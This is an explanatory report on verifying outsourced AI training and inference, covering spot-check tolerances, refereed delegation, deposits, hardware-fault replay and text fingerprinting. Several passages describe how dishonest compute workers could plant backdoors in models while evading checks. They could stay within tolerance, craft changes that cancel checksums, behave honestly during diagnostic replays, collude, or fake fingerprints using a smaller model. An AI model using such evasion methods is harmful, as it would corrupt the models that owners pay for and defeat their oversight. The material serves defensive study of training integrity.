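Calibration would add about 11 percent to the run's computation, because five segments of 2,000 steps make up 1 percent of the run and would be trained once and then replayed on ten GPUs. An owner can spread this over several similar runs, or calibrate on fewer types of GPU if it knows which types the provider and committee will use.

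Longer segments save storage. Keeping a checkpoint for every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (about 1.1 trillion bytes each), while keeping one every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes. Longer segments also reduce computation, because the committee loads and authenticates fewer checkpoints. With one-step segments and the same 5 percent check rate, the total computation would be 16.5 times that of the unverified run. Su and colleagues calculate that the rounding logs proposed by Srivastava and colleagues would need 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG in this setting and 4.75 times the overhead.

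But these storage figures are for training only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters with plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state to save. If the provider trained all 4 billion with Adam and saved everything in 32 bits, each checkpoint would take 48 gigabytes and the whole set about 24 terabytes.

Using Adam would also expose a gap in the security tests, because Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state. The gradients that OVIG compares at the end of a segment depend on the weights and the batch, not on Adam's running averages, so a verifier comparing them can't tell whether those averages are false. False averages would then affect later updates, even if the provider computed everything else honestly. OVIG includes a separate consistency check for the optimizer state, but the attack tests don't measure how well it works.

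### Small deviations over a long run

A worker that stays inside the tolerance passes every check, however many segments the verifier replays. OVIG judges each segment separately, so a worker can deviate by the full tolerance in every one. As with proof-of-learning, a boundary calibrated early in training is looser than necessary later. Recalibrating during the run would tighten it but take more computation.

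OVIG's test against an adversary that knew the boundary lasted only 100 steps, one ten-thousandth the length of the run in the cost estimate, so it provides little evidence about whether small changes accumulate over a long run. Yao and colleagues tested whether small changes could accumulate across the layers of a finished model. In 1,250 attempts on each of three models, changes within the measured tolerances never produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted. This result may not apply to training, because each training step passes its errors on to the next, whereas a finished model processes every new input with the same weights.

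Ge and colleagues address the problem by keeping a running total. Their system checks *differentially private* training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. The trainer caps the length of each example's gradient at C, averages the results, and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to cheat.

At each checked step, the verifier divides the difference between the reported and recomputed gradients by C and adds the result to a running total. It stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed budget. For GPT-2, differences of up to 0.00174 count towards this total, and the budget is 0.72. With a check rate of 10 percent, a worker that deviates by 0.0017 at every step adds an average of 0.00017 per step and exceeds the budget after about 4,200 steps, which is before the end of the runs, which lasted 5,630 or 6,570 steps.

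Larger differences trigger the 64-bit recomputation. The verifier accepts these gradients only if they differ from the 64-bit result by less than 0.0049, and it does so at most 17 times per run.

The worker can't predict which steps will be randomly checked, so the running totals also limit deviations at unchecked steps. Ge and colleagues prove that a GPT-2 worker has at most a 5 percent chance of passing if its deviations within the tolerance add up to more than 9.5 times C over the run. Without running totals, a worker could deviate by 0.0049 at each of 6,570 steps, for a total of 32.

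In tests at several points during training, small deviations moved the model towards a chosen target in proportion to their size. If the effects of small deviations simply add up, a worker that uses the whole allowance of 9.5 should therefore have about as much influence as one that submits nine or ten completely false gradients. Ge and colleagues assume that the effects add up but did not test this over a full run.

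Ge and colleagues tested what a worker could gain from 50 completely false gradients. The model's score improved by less than one point on five of six tasks, and by 2.3 points on the sixth. But these false gradients were meant to make the model more accurate. A backdoor might need fewer of them, and Ge and colleagues do not claim to have tried every kind of attack.

Running totals can also cause false rejections, because rounding differences in honest runs use up the budget too. In the worst honest GPT-2 run, they were expected to use 73 percent of it. If these differences were 30 percent larger than in the calibration runs, the risk of stopping an honest run would exceed the target of 0.1 percent. Longer runs need a larger budget, which also lets a dishonest worker deviate more.

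With a 10 percent check rate, the system added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the time to fine-tune small language models. OVIG could keep a similar total across the segments it replays with almost no extra computation. A verifier might also add up the differences as vectors. Random rounding errors would then mostly cancel out, while a worker that kept pushing the weights in one direction would leave a large total. However, two types of GPU may differ in a consistent direction even when the workers are honest, so this total would need calibration too.

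## How is a disagreement settled without repeating the whole run?

An owner without a trusted verifier can hire two workers to each do the whole job separately. If they return identical models and aren't colluding, the owner can accept the result. If the models differ, at least one worker is wrong, but it would be slow to train a third time to find out which. In *refereed delegation*, a referee looks for the point where the two workers' records first differ and recomputes only the work done there.

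Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) for clients who send the same program to several cloud servers. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner independently arrived at nearly the same procedure, which they call the *verification game*. Their system, Truebit, lets programs on the Ethereum blockchain hand long computations to outside machines. The computers that maintain the blockchain act as referee, so the referee's share of the work has to be tiny.

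Both designs follow a program one processor instruction at a time, which is impractical for a model with gigabytes of weights. Verde, by Arun and colleagues, adapts the idea to neural networks by first finding the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it.

### A search over 1,024 checkpoints

Suppose workers A and B each train for 102,400 steps and hash a checkpoint every 100 steps. They start from the owner's weights, so they agree on checkpoint 0, but they disagree on checkpoint 1,024. The referee asks both for their hash of checkpoint 512. If the hashes match, the records part later, and if they differ, the records part at or before that checkpoint. Each comparison halves the range. Here is the search if the first difference is at checkpoint 700:

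| Round | Checkpoint compared | Hashes | Where the first difference can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

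After ten rounds, the referee knows that A and B had the same weights at checkpoint 699 and different weights at checkpoint 700, so at least one of them computed a step incorrectly between the two. Both reload checkpoint 699, repeat the 100 steps (0.1 percent of the run) and send a hash after each one. The first step where their hashes differ is the one in dispute.

Sending more hashes per round shortens the search. With t checkpoints and c hashes per round, the search takes log t / log c rounds, so 32 hashes per round would be enough to search 1,024 checkpoints in two rounds. Verde's workers send all their hashes at once because they save fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time. Even 1,024 hashes take up only 33 kilobytes.

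Producing the hashes takes longer than sending them. At 15 seconds each, the time Arun and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, hashing all 102,400 steps would take almost 18 days on one processor. Verde therefore starts with a few widely spaced checkpoints and adds finer ones only inside the disputed segment, over several levels if the run is long. With N checkpoints per level, each worker repeats at most this share of the run:

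1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With N = 20, that is 5.3 percent, and the 32-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 640 gigabytes. With N = 100, the figures are 1 percent and 3.2 terabytes. Saving Adam's optimizer state as well would triple the storage.

### From one step to one operation

The referee may not have enough memory to run even one step of a large model. Verde therefore has the workers list every operation in the disputed step, including those that compute the gradients and update the weights. For each operation, they record its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

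The checkpoint hashes in the first search are Merkle roots of these lists, so a worker can't change its account of the step once the referee has found it.

In the four-worker example, a step on worker 1's observation alone (y = 3, with the weight at 1) consists of four operations. Suppose B falsifies the second:

| Operation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the observation from the weight | −2 | −2 |
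| Multiply by 2 to get the gradient | −4 | +20 |
| Multiply by the learning rate, 0.1 | −0.4 | +2 |
| Subtract the result from the weight | 1.4 | −1 |

The records first differ at the second row, where both workers start from −2. The referee multiplies −2 by 2, gets −4, and rules against B without computing anything else.

Sometimes the referee doesn't have to compute anything. If the workers list different operations, it consults the owner's specification of the model. If they list different inputs, it checks where the input came from. A worker can use a Merkle proof to show that a weight belongs to the agreed checkpoint. If the input came from an earlier operation, both workers have already agreed on that operation's output.

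Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee does two orders of magnitude less work than running the model takes, but they report no timings. The largest operation in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers. The referee can break it into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop could handle.

### One honest worker is enough

If A is honest, its whole record is correct. Both workers therefore start from correct values at the first operation where their records differ, and recomputing that operation confirms A's answer. B can lie about any hash, but this only changes where the referee catches it. When more than two workers disagree, the referee settles the disputes in pairs and upholds the honest result every time.

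An owner who wants to guard against three bad workers (f = 3) therefore needs only four workers in total (f + 1), instead of the seven (2f + 1) that a majority vote requires.

If every worker is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining worker's false result. If they all return the same false model, there is no dispute to settle. In a large pool where 30 percent of workers collude, two workers drawn at random would both be colluders in 9 percent of jobs. Arun and colleagues also warn that workers in the same data centre may suffer related faults.

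A second worker roughly doubles the computation. If both workers need RepOps to get matching bits and it slows them by 60 percent, the job takes 3.2 times the original computation. In return, the owner catches even a single false step in a run of a million, provided one worker is honest. Occasional spot checks would almost certainly miss such a step, but they can catch a lazy worker with far less computation.

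### Recomputing only when someone objects

*Optimistic* verification avoids most of the second worker's computation by accepting a result unless someone challenges it. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects cheating asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor's Merkle root differs from the trainer's, the two search for the point where their records diverge, and a judge with little computing power can repeat the disputed part of the training. This also protects the trainer from false accusations, since the auditor must show exactly where the training went wrong. A trainer who refuses to answer in time fails the audit.

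In the prototype, keeping rounding logs made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and an audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. If clients demanded audits of one run in 20, the average overhead would be roughly 27 to 49 percent, mostly from keeping logs for runs that nobody audits. On matching hardware, where exact replay needs no rounding logs, the overhead would be little more than 5 percent.

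The weakness is that audits depend on the client's suspicion, and a good backdoor gives the client no reason to be suspicious, so some audits should be random. To check the outputs of finished models, Yao and colleagues let anyone challenge a result and also have the system pick some results at random. The chance of catching a cheat is then about the sum of the two rates. If random audits cover 5 percent of results and volunteers challenge another 3 percent, the chance is 8 percent, and it falls to 5 percent if the volunteers stop.

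### How large a deposit has to be

At such low rates, most cheating goes unnoticed, so optimistic systems rely on making the rare catch expensive. The worker puts up a deposit D before it starts and receives its payment R only after the checks. If it fails a check, it loses both. Suppose that cheating saves the worker an amount G and that the verifier catches it with probability P. Cheating then loses money on average if

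P · (R + D) > G

or, solved for the deposit,

D > G/P − R

Take a run that costs the worker $1 million and has 500 segments, of which the verifier replays 25 at random. The table shows the smallest total penalty, R + D, that cancels the gain:

| Segments skipped | Saving | Chance of a catch | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 5% | $40,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | 40% | $49,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | 93% | $107,000 |
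| 500 | $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

If the owner has promised $1.2 million and withholds it until the audit, this worker has no reason to cheat even without a deposit. A worker paid in advance would have to deposit up to $1 million.

False rejections raise these figures, because honest workers sometimes lose their money too. If an honest worker fails the audit with probability r, P − r replaces P in the formula. With r at 0.5 percent, the penalty in the first row rises to about $44,000. Su and colleagues note that no deposit works unless P is greater than r. Otherwise, honest workers lose their money at least as often as cheats.

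### Saboteurs don't count the same costs

The calculation changes when a worker gains something from the false model itself. Call the value of that V. The worker collects it only if the tampering goes undetected, so the condition becomes

P · (R + D) > G + (1 − P) · V

Suppose a backdoor is worth $50 million to whoever plants it, and one tampered segment is enough. If the chance of catching it is 5 percent, the deposit needed to deter them would have to be about $949 million, which no honest worker would put up for a $1.2 million contract. Raising the chance to 50 percent reduces the deposit to about $49 million. With an honest second worker and a referee, the chance is 100 percent, so the backdoor never reaches the owner and is worth nothing. Spending more on checking is therefore far more effective against a saboteur than requiring a bigger deposit.

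Even these figures hold only if the owner can estimate V. A government or a competitor may value the damage at more than any deposit, and the person who tampers may not be the one who loses the deposit. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, mention an intern who attacked ByteDance's training of a language model, for which the company reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages. A deposit from the employer probably wouldn't have stopped the intern.

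Teutsch and Reitwießner describe a similar problem caused by outside interests. Someone who stands to lose 1,000 ether when a computation finishes may be willing to give up a 10-ether deposit to delay it with a false answer.

### Why checkers stop checking

Deposits that work create a new problem, known as the *verifier's dilemma*. Once nobody cheats, a checker who is paid for catching cheats earns nothing. If a check costs $1,000 and the reward for exposing a false run is $50,000, checking pays only if at least 2 percent of runs are false. Below that rate, a checker does better by approving every run without checking it, which makes cheating profitable again.

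A larger reward only lowers the threshold. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking costs anything and checkers can report only "pass" or "fail", no stable arrangement makes all workers and checkers reliably honest. The reward may also go to someone else. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) shows that when a system pays only one successful challenger, it is either impossible or very hard to keep honest challengers from losing money while still deterring cheating.

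Teutsch and Reitwießner use deliberate errors to give checkers a reason to keep checking. About once in 1,000 tasks, Truebit forces the worker to submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever spots it. The jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of one check to cover the 999 checks that found nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verification would add 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself to the client's bill.

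That may be acceptable for small computations. But if checking means repeating a $1 million training run, the jackpot would have to be $1 billion. Truebit also limits each jackpot to a third of its prize fund, so the fund would need $3 billion.

Hiring two workers from the start largely avoids the dilemma, as long as each commits to its model before it sees the other's.

### Flags hidden in the training log

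Zhao and colleagues found a more efficient way to give checkers something to find. They wanted miners to train useful models instead of solving useless puzzles, as Bitcoin miners do. Their version of proof-of-learning only has to make cheating less profitable than honest training, a property they call *incentive security*, so it doesn't have to catch every cheat.

The scheme works as follows:

1. A public seed, computed from the latest block of the blockchain and the worker's identity, fixes the order of the training data.
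2. In a secret fifth of the segments, the worker uses one of two alternative seeds. The training there is just as good, but the weights come out differently. These segments are the *flags*.
3. The worker commits to its checkpoints and its list of flags.
4. Five verifiers jointly draw some segments at random and replay them. For each one, they report whether it is normal, a flag of the first kind or a flag of the second kind.
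5. A verifier earns a reward for every flag it identifies correctly, and pays twice that amount for a wrong report.

If a fifth of the segments are flagged, the reward for a flag has to be about 11 times the cost of replaying a segment. An honest verifier then earns an average of 2.2 replay costs per segment and spends 1.2, because each flag takes a second replay to identify. A lazy verifier who always reports "normal" is wrong a fifth of the time and loses an average of 4.4 replay costs per segment.

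A dishonest worker can also exploit the flags by declaring a false segment to be one. A verifier who finds that the segment is not normal tries only one of the two alternative seeds, and if that fails too, assumes the worker used the other. The verifiers therefore expose a false segment only half the time they replay it. This falls to 31 percent if one of the five verifiers colludes with the worker, and to 12.5 percent if two do.

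Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image classifiers, with 1,000 segments per run, no deposit and a reward of twice the training cost. When workers did not race each other for the reward, honest training was the most profitable choice even if the verifiers replayed only one segment. This agrees with the deposit formula, since losing the payment is already a heavy penalty. When the verifiers replayed 50 segments, each needed 6.1 percent of the training time, so the five together needed about 31 percent.

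The attacks on the original proof-of-learning failed because the worker no longer chose its data order and the verifiers allowed no tolerance. This defence requires exact replay, or at least a very small tolerance between different machines. Zhao and colleagues also concede that a worker with an outside reason to corrupt the model would require more defences, such as tests for anomalies in training. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) adopted the flags for another blockchain based on training.

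### Verde on Gensyn's network

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, set out to build a market in which anyone could rent out a machine for training. Its *Litepaper* (2022) combined proof-of-learning, a search for disputed operations, and Truebit's jackpots. The company has since marked that design as outdated and replaced much of it.

Arun and colleagues say Verde's referee could be a program on a blockchain or a jury of verifiers. But Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which makes it awkward to recompute even one neural network operation there, and they left this problem to later work.

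Gensyn's 2025 test network used Verde to check evaluations. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes Judge as a system in which several providers run the same AI model to grade answers, and Verde settles any disagreement. Judge was first used in a game where models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. The network also had a product for joint reinforcement learning, RL Swarm, but Gensyn's overview of the network mentions Verde only in connection with Judge.

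In April 2026, Gensyn (2026) launched Delphi, a prediction market in which AI models decide the outcomes. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, anyone who doubts a decision can rerun the model with Gensyn's reproducible software. A single answer takes so little computation that they can repeat all of it instead of searching for the disputed operation.

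By November 2026, Gensyn's developer documentation listed RL Swarm among its archived products, with no official swarms running. The current software issues a receipt for each answer, and a "verify" command repeats the computation and compares the results. An update to one operation changed its output bits, so some older receipts no longer pass. If the workers and the referee in a training dispute used different versions, their results could also differ, and the referee might rule against an honest worker.

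## What do large training runs already recompute?

Developers of large models already repeat some training steps, mainly to find chips that return wrong numbers without reporting an error. This silent data corruption happens routinely in a large cluster, even though it is rare on any one chip. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected it to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. That count excludes any errors that did not stop the run.

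### Google repeats suspicious steps

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in which the system immediately repeats any step whose metrics look suspicious. It compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip to locate the error, then excludes the faulty chip from the run. The method depends on deterministic training. Finding the faulty chip takes a few minutes, whereas in Google's earlier large runs it could take many hours. Engineers stopped those runs to look for the chip, then went back and repeated many steps that might have been wrong.

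Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of these replays revealed a real hardware error. The other 94 percent were false alarms, but each required little more than one extra step of computation, so Google could tolerate sensitive alarms. Replays and rollbacks for debugging the model used far more computation, around 4.5 percent of all steps.

### ByteDance narrows down the faulty machine

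*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the size of the gradient, and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Most failures have ordinary causes, so the system first tests the hardware, restarts the job and undoes recent code changes. It replays training only if the job still fails. Across 19 large jobs, 1.23 percent of failures reached the replay step.

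The replay finds a faulty machine by elimination. For example, machine 13 might be faulty in a set of 24, numbered 0 to 23. The system divides the machines into six groups of four neighbours, and each group trains a version of the model with fewer layers. The group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong. The system then regroups the machines so that each group contains every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Machine 13 must be the faulty one because it is the only machine in both groups. Two rounds are enough if exactly one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and if the fault appears both times.

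Many faults are harder to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues calculate that using the usual replay method to diagnose a chip that errs in one replay out of 10,000 would take as much computation as training about three complete models.

Their own system, SDCHunter, checks for smaller signs of a fault. After an alarm, it splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same batches. It compares hashes of the results each group of layers passes to the next. A single wrong bit makes the hashes differ, even if the loss looks normal. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is right, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work.

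SDCHunter replays fewer than 100 steps before the job can resume without the suspect machines, usually within an hour. Engineers then search those machines for the faulty chip while training continues on the others. By mid-2026, the system had found 40 defective GPUs. ByteDance always keeps training deterministic so that replayed results can be compared, and measured that this changes step time by less than 0.01 percent.

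### What the alarms miss

SDCHunter needs something else to raise the alarm first, and the obvious alarms are poor. Zheng and colleagues altered values during training and recorded how many of these faults each method detected:

| Method | Faults detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 steps |
| Watching the size of the gradient | 17% | 109 steps |
| Setting limits on the optimizer's running averages | 33% | 25 steps |
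| SDCHunter's hash comparison | 91% | 3 steps |

Real faults are just as hard to see. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance, only three caused a visible failure. Their system, AEGIS, found the others by checking individual operations during training.

Some of AEGIS's checks use work that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later in the same step. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed results, which should be identical.

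Other checks use checksums for matrix multiplication, as in this example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.

The software can calculate the same totals without using the product. It adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those sums to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. For large matrices, this takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If the totals differ by more than rounding error, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the multiplication while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the results bit for bit. ByteDance kept the total overhead to 0.86 percent by applying the checksums to only a sample of operations.

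In their TrainSDC study, Xia and colleagues tested alarms that trigger a replay before a faulty step can change the weights. They used two models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. The alarms caught 78 to 86 percent of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers at once, but only 41 to 43 percent of faults that corrupted ten. There was one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

Missing small errors may be acceptable if they do no harm. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look only for updates that could damage the model, and repeat the latest step when they find one. This effectively limited the damage on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But Ma and colleagues found on their faulty servers that a normal loss doesn't show that training was correct.

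### Why a quiet tamperer can escape

Alarms meant to catch accidental faults flag unusual values, but a tamperer can choose ordinary ones. A lazy worker that returns 0 causes no jump in the loss, and a worker planting a backdoor can keep its gradients within the normal range.

A worker can also easily cheat the checksum in the matrix example. Changing the first row of the product from (19, 22) to (20, 21) leaves the total at 41. Random faults rarely cancel out like this, but a tamperer can choose changes that do. The verifier could instead weight the columns by secret random numbers. For example, weights of 1 and 2 give 63 for the true row and 62 for the false one.

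Repeating a step on the same machine usually exposes a faulty chip, because its errors are unpredictable and the two results differ, but a tamperer can return the same false result twice so that the checksums match. A tamperer can also behave honestly whenever it recognises a diagnostic replay, in which case ByteDance's search by elimination finds nothing. To catch tampering, the verifier has to repeat the step on a machine the worker doesn't control and compare the result's hash with the one the worker committed to during the original run.

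Collusion defeats the comparisons between groups too. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one of the copies they compare is healthy, because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. They acknowledge that comparison can't resolve a case where every copy is wrong in the same way. This is very unlikely by chance, but an attacker who controls enough machines could arrange it.

None of these published accounts from Google and ByteDance describes routine spot-checks meant to catch workers that tamper on purpose. Lei and colleagues at ByteDance came closest by periodically repeating whole training tasks without waiting for an alarm. They compared the losses, which matched every time, but a backdoor need not change the loss.

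This is understandable, since these companies train on machines they manage themselves and have much more experience with broken chips than with sabotage. Guarding against both would take little extra computation. If Google picked another 0.25 percent of steps at random and repeated them on independent machines, it would have a 92 percent chance of catching a worker that tampered with 1,000 steps, and a 22 percent chance if the worker tampered with 100.

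### Five terabytes per checkpoint

Google repeats a suspicious step immediately, but a verifier who picks steps to check afterwards needs stored checkpoints. Wan and colleagues put the memory for the Adam optimizer at six times that of the weights, or about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. That is twice the earlier estimate of 2.4 terabytes for the same model, because developers usually store the optimizer state and a more precise copy of the weights in 32 bits.

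Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHECKMATE*, estimate from Meta's figures that each step of training Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model took 4.58 seconds. At that speed, a 54-day run has about 1.02 million steps:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to replay one segment on an equally large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020,000 | 5,000 PB | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 10,200 | 50 PB | 8 minutes |
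| 393 | 2,600 | 13 PB | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 5 PB | 76 minutes |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, or $20,000 per petabyte (PB), keeping a checkpoint for every 100 steps would cost about $1 million a month, and keeping one for every step would cost about $100 million. At the cloud prices Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the GPU time for the whole run would cost around $190 million. Storage is therefore affordable with segments of 100 steps, but not with segments of one.

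The operator can store much less if the verifier draws segments to check every day and lets the operator delete most of the other checkpoints. One day's checkpoints at 100-step intervals take up about 0.9 petabytes. The operator would still need to keep some older checkpoints in case a failed check forces it to go back to one.

Loading a checkpoint also takes time. Wan and colleagues found that restarting a job on around 10,000 GPUs, including finding new machines and loading the checkpoint, often took more than ten minutes. If each replay of a 100-step segment began with a ten-minute restart, the restart would take longer than recomputing the steps. Checking 1 percent of segments would occupy a cluster of the same size for about 2.3 percent of the run's duration.

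Saving the state, by contrast, needn't slow training much. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead, even on 16,384 GPUs. Each GPU saves only its own share, which would be around 300 megabytes for the 405-billion-parameter model. The system copies that share to ordinary computer memory while training continues and sends a backup to another machine. But these checkpoints are for recovering from crashes, and the system alternates between two memory buffers, so new copies soon overwrite old ones. A verifier would have to save the selected checkpoints elsewhere.

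### Checkmate's copy on separate machines

Bhardwaj and colleagues go further and move checkpointing off the GPUs. In data-parallel training, the GPUs already send each other the averaged gradients over the network. Their system, Checkmate, marks one copy of each gradient for the network switches to forward to a separate group of CPU machines. These machines hold their own copy of the weights and optimizer state and apply the same updates as the GPUs. They can keep up because applying a gradient takes far less work than computing one.

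For Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that this would take 166,000 CPU-machine hours, or 128 machines running for all 54 days. It would also need less than 0.8 percent more network equipment. In return, the GPU time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work after crashes would fall from over 300,000 hours to 4,367, cutting costs by about $2.6 million.

The actual tests were much smaller, with 12 GPUs, up to four CPU machines and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Training with Checkmate ran as fast as training without checkpoints. When the team interrupted training of an image classifier at every second step and restored it from the CPU copy, the loss exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run throughout. Checkmate doesn't yet support common training methods that divide the weights and optimizer state among GPUs.

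Checkmate doesn't check the gradients, so in the four-worker example its CPU machine would receive the false average of +2 and move its own weight to 0.8, just like the workers. Checkmate would only expose a worker that changed the weights in some other way, such as by replacing them with an edited model.

Even so, a copy like this could make spot-checks more effective if an independent party ran the CPU machines and the switches. As in Liu and Sharma's checker, the verifier could decide whether to check each step as it arrived, which would keep every segment one step long. The verifier would still have to recompute the chosen gradients on GPUs.

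### Checking text from strangers' machines

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the company Prime Intellect used strangers' machines to generate the answers. A machine's owner could save money by running a smaller model than agreed, or submit text designed to teach the model being trained something harmful.

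The project checked the workers with *TOPLOC* (2025). Each worker sends its text with a short fingerprint of the model's internal values from when it generated the text. The verifier runs the same text through the correct model and checks whether the resulting values match the fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences, so the worker and the verifier can use different GPUs.

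In the *TOPLOC* tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprints took less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the internal values. According to *INTELLECT-2*, the verifier can check text up to 100 times faster than a worker generates it. Checking everything would therefore add as little as 1 percent to the generation time, and checking a random sample would add even less. Workers earn rewards for valid batches and incur penalties for invalid ones, and they don't know which batches the verifier will check.

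Checking a text is faster than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text. A language model generates one token at a time, and the GPU reads all the weights from memory for each one. Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes, and the GPU reads 3 terabytes per second. Each token takes about 21 milliseconds, so 1,000 tokens take about 21 seconds. The verifier can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel and read the weights only once. This takes about 64 trillion operations, or 0.16 seconds on a GPU that performs 400 trillion per second.

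The advantage shrinks when a worker generates many texts together, because it can use the weights for all of them each time it reads them. With 50 texts at a time, the worker in this example would still take about 21 seconds and the verifier 8, so checking would be less than three times as fast as generating.

Training offers no such saving. The text already exists when the worker computes a gradient, so the worker, like the verifier, processes all the tokens at once. A verifier who repeats the calculation does the same operations and needs about as much time. Checksums with secret random weights could reduce the arithmetic, but the verifier would need the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication. Those records are very large. AFTUNE stored well over 100 gigabytes for a fine-tuning job that lasted about a minute.

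A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the correct model wrote the text. A worker could write it with a smaller model, then run it once through the correct model to obtain a valid fingerprint. That single run takes little compute, for the same reason that checking does. The validators in *INTELLECT-2* also check how the worker chose its tokens and whether the data makes sense. A worker might still generate extra answers with the correct model and submit only those that push training in the direction the worker wants, unless the protocol fixes the prompts and random seeds in advance.

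Not every open run relies on untrusted workers: for Open-1B in 2026, Gensyn asked strangers only to check steps.
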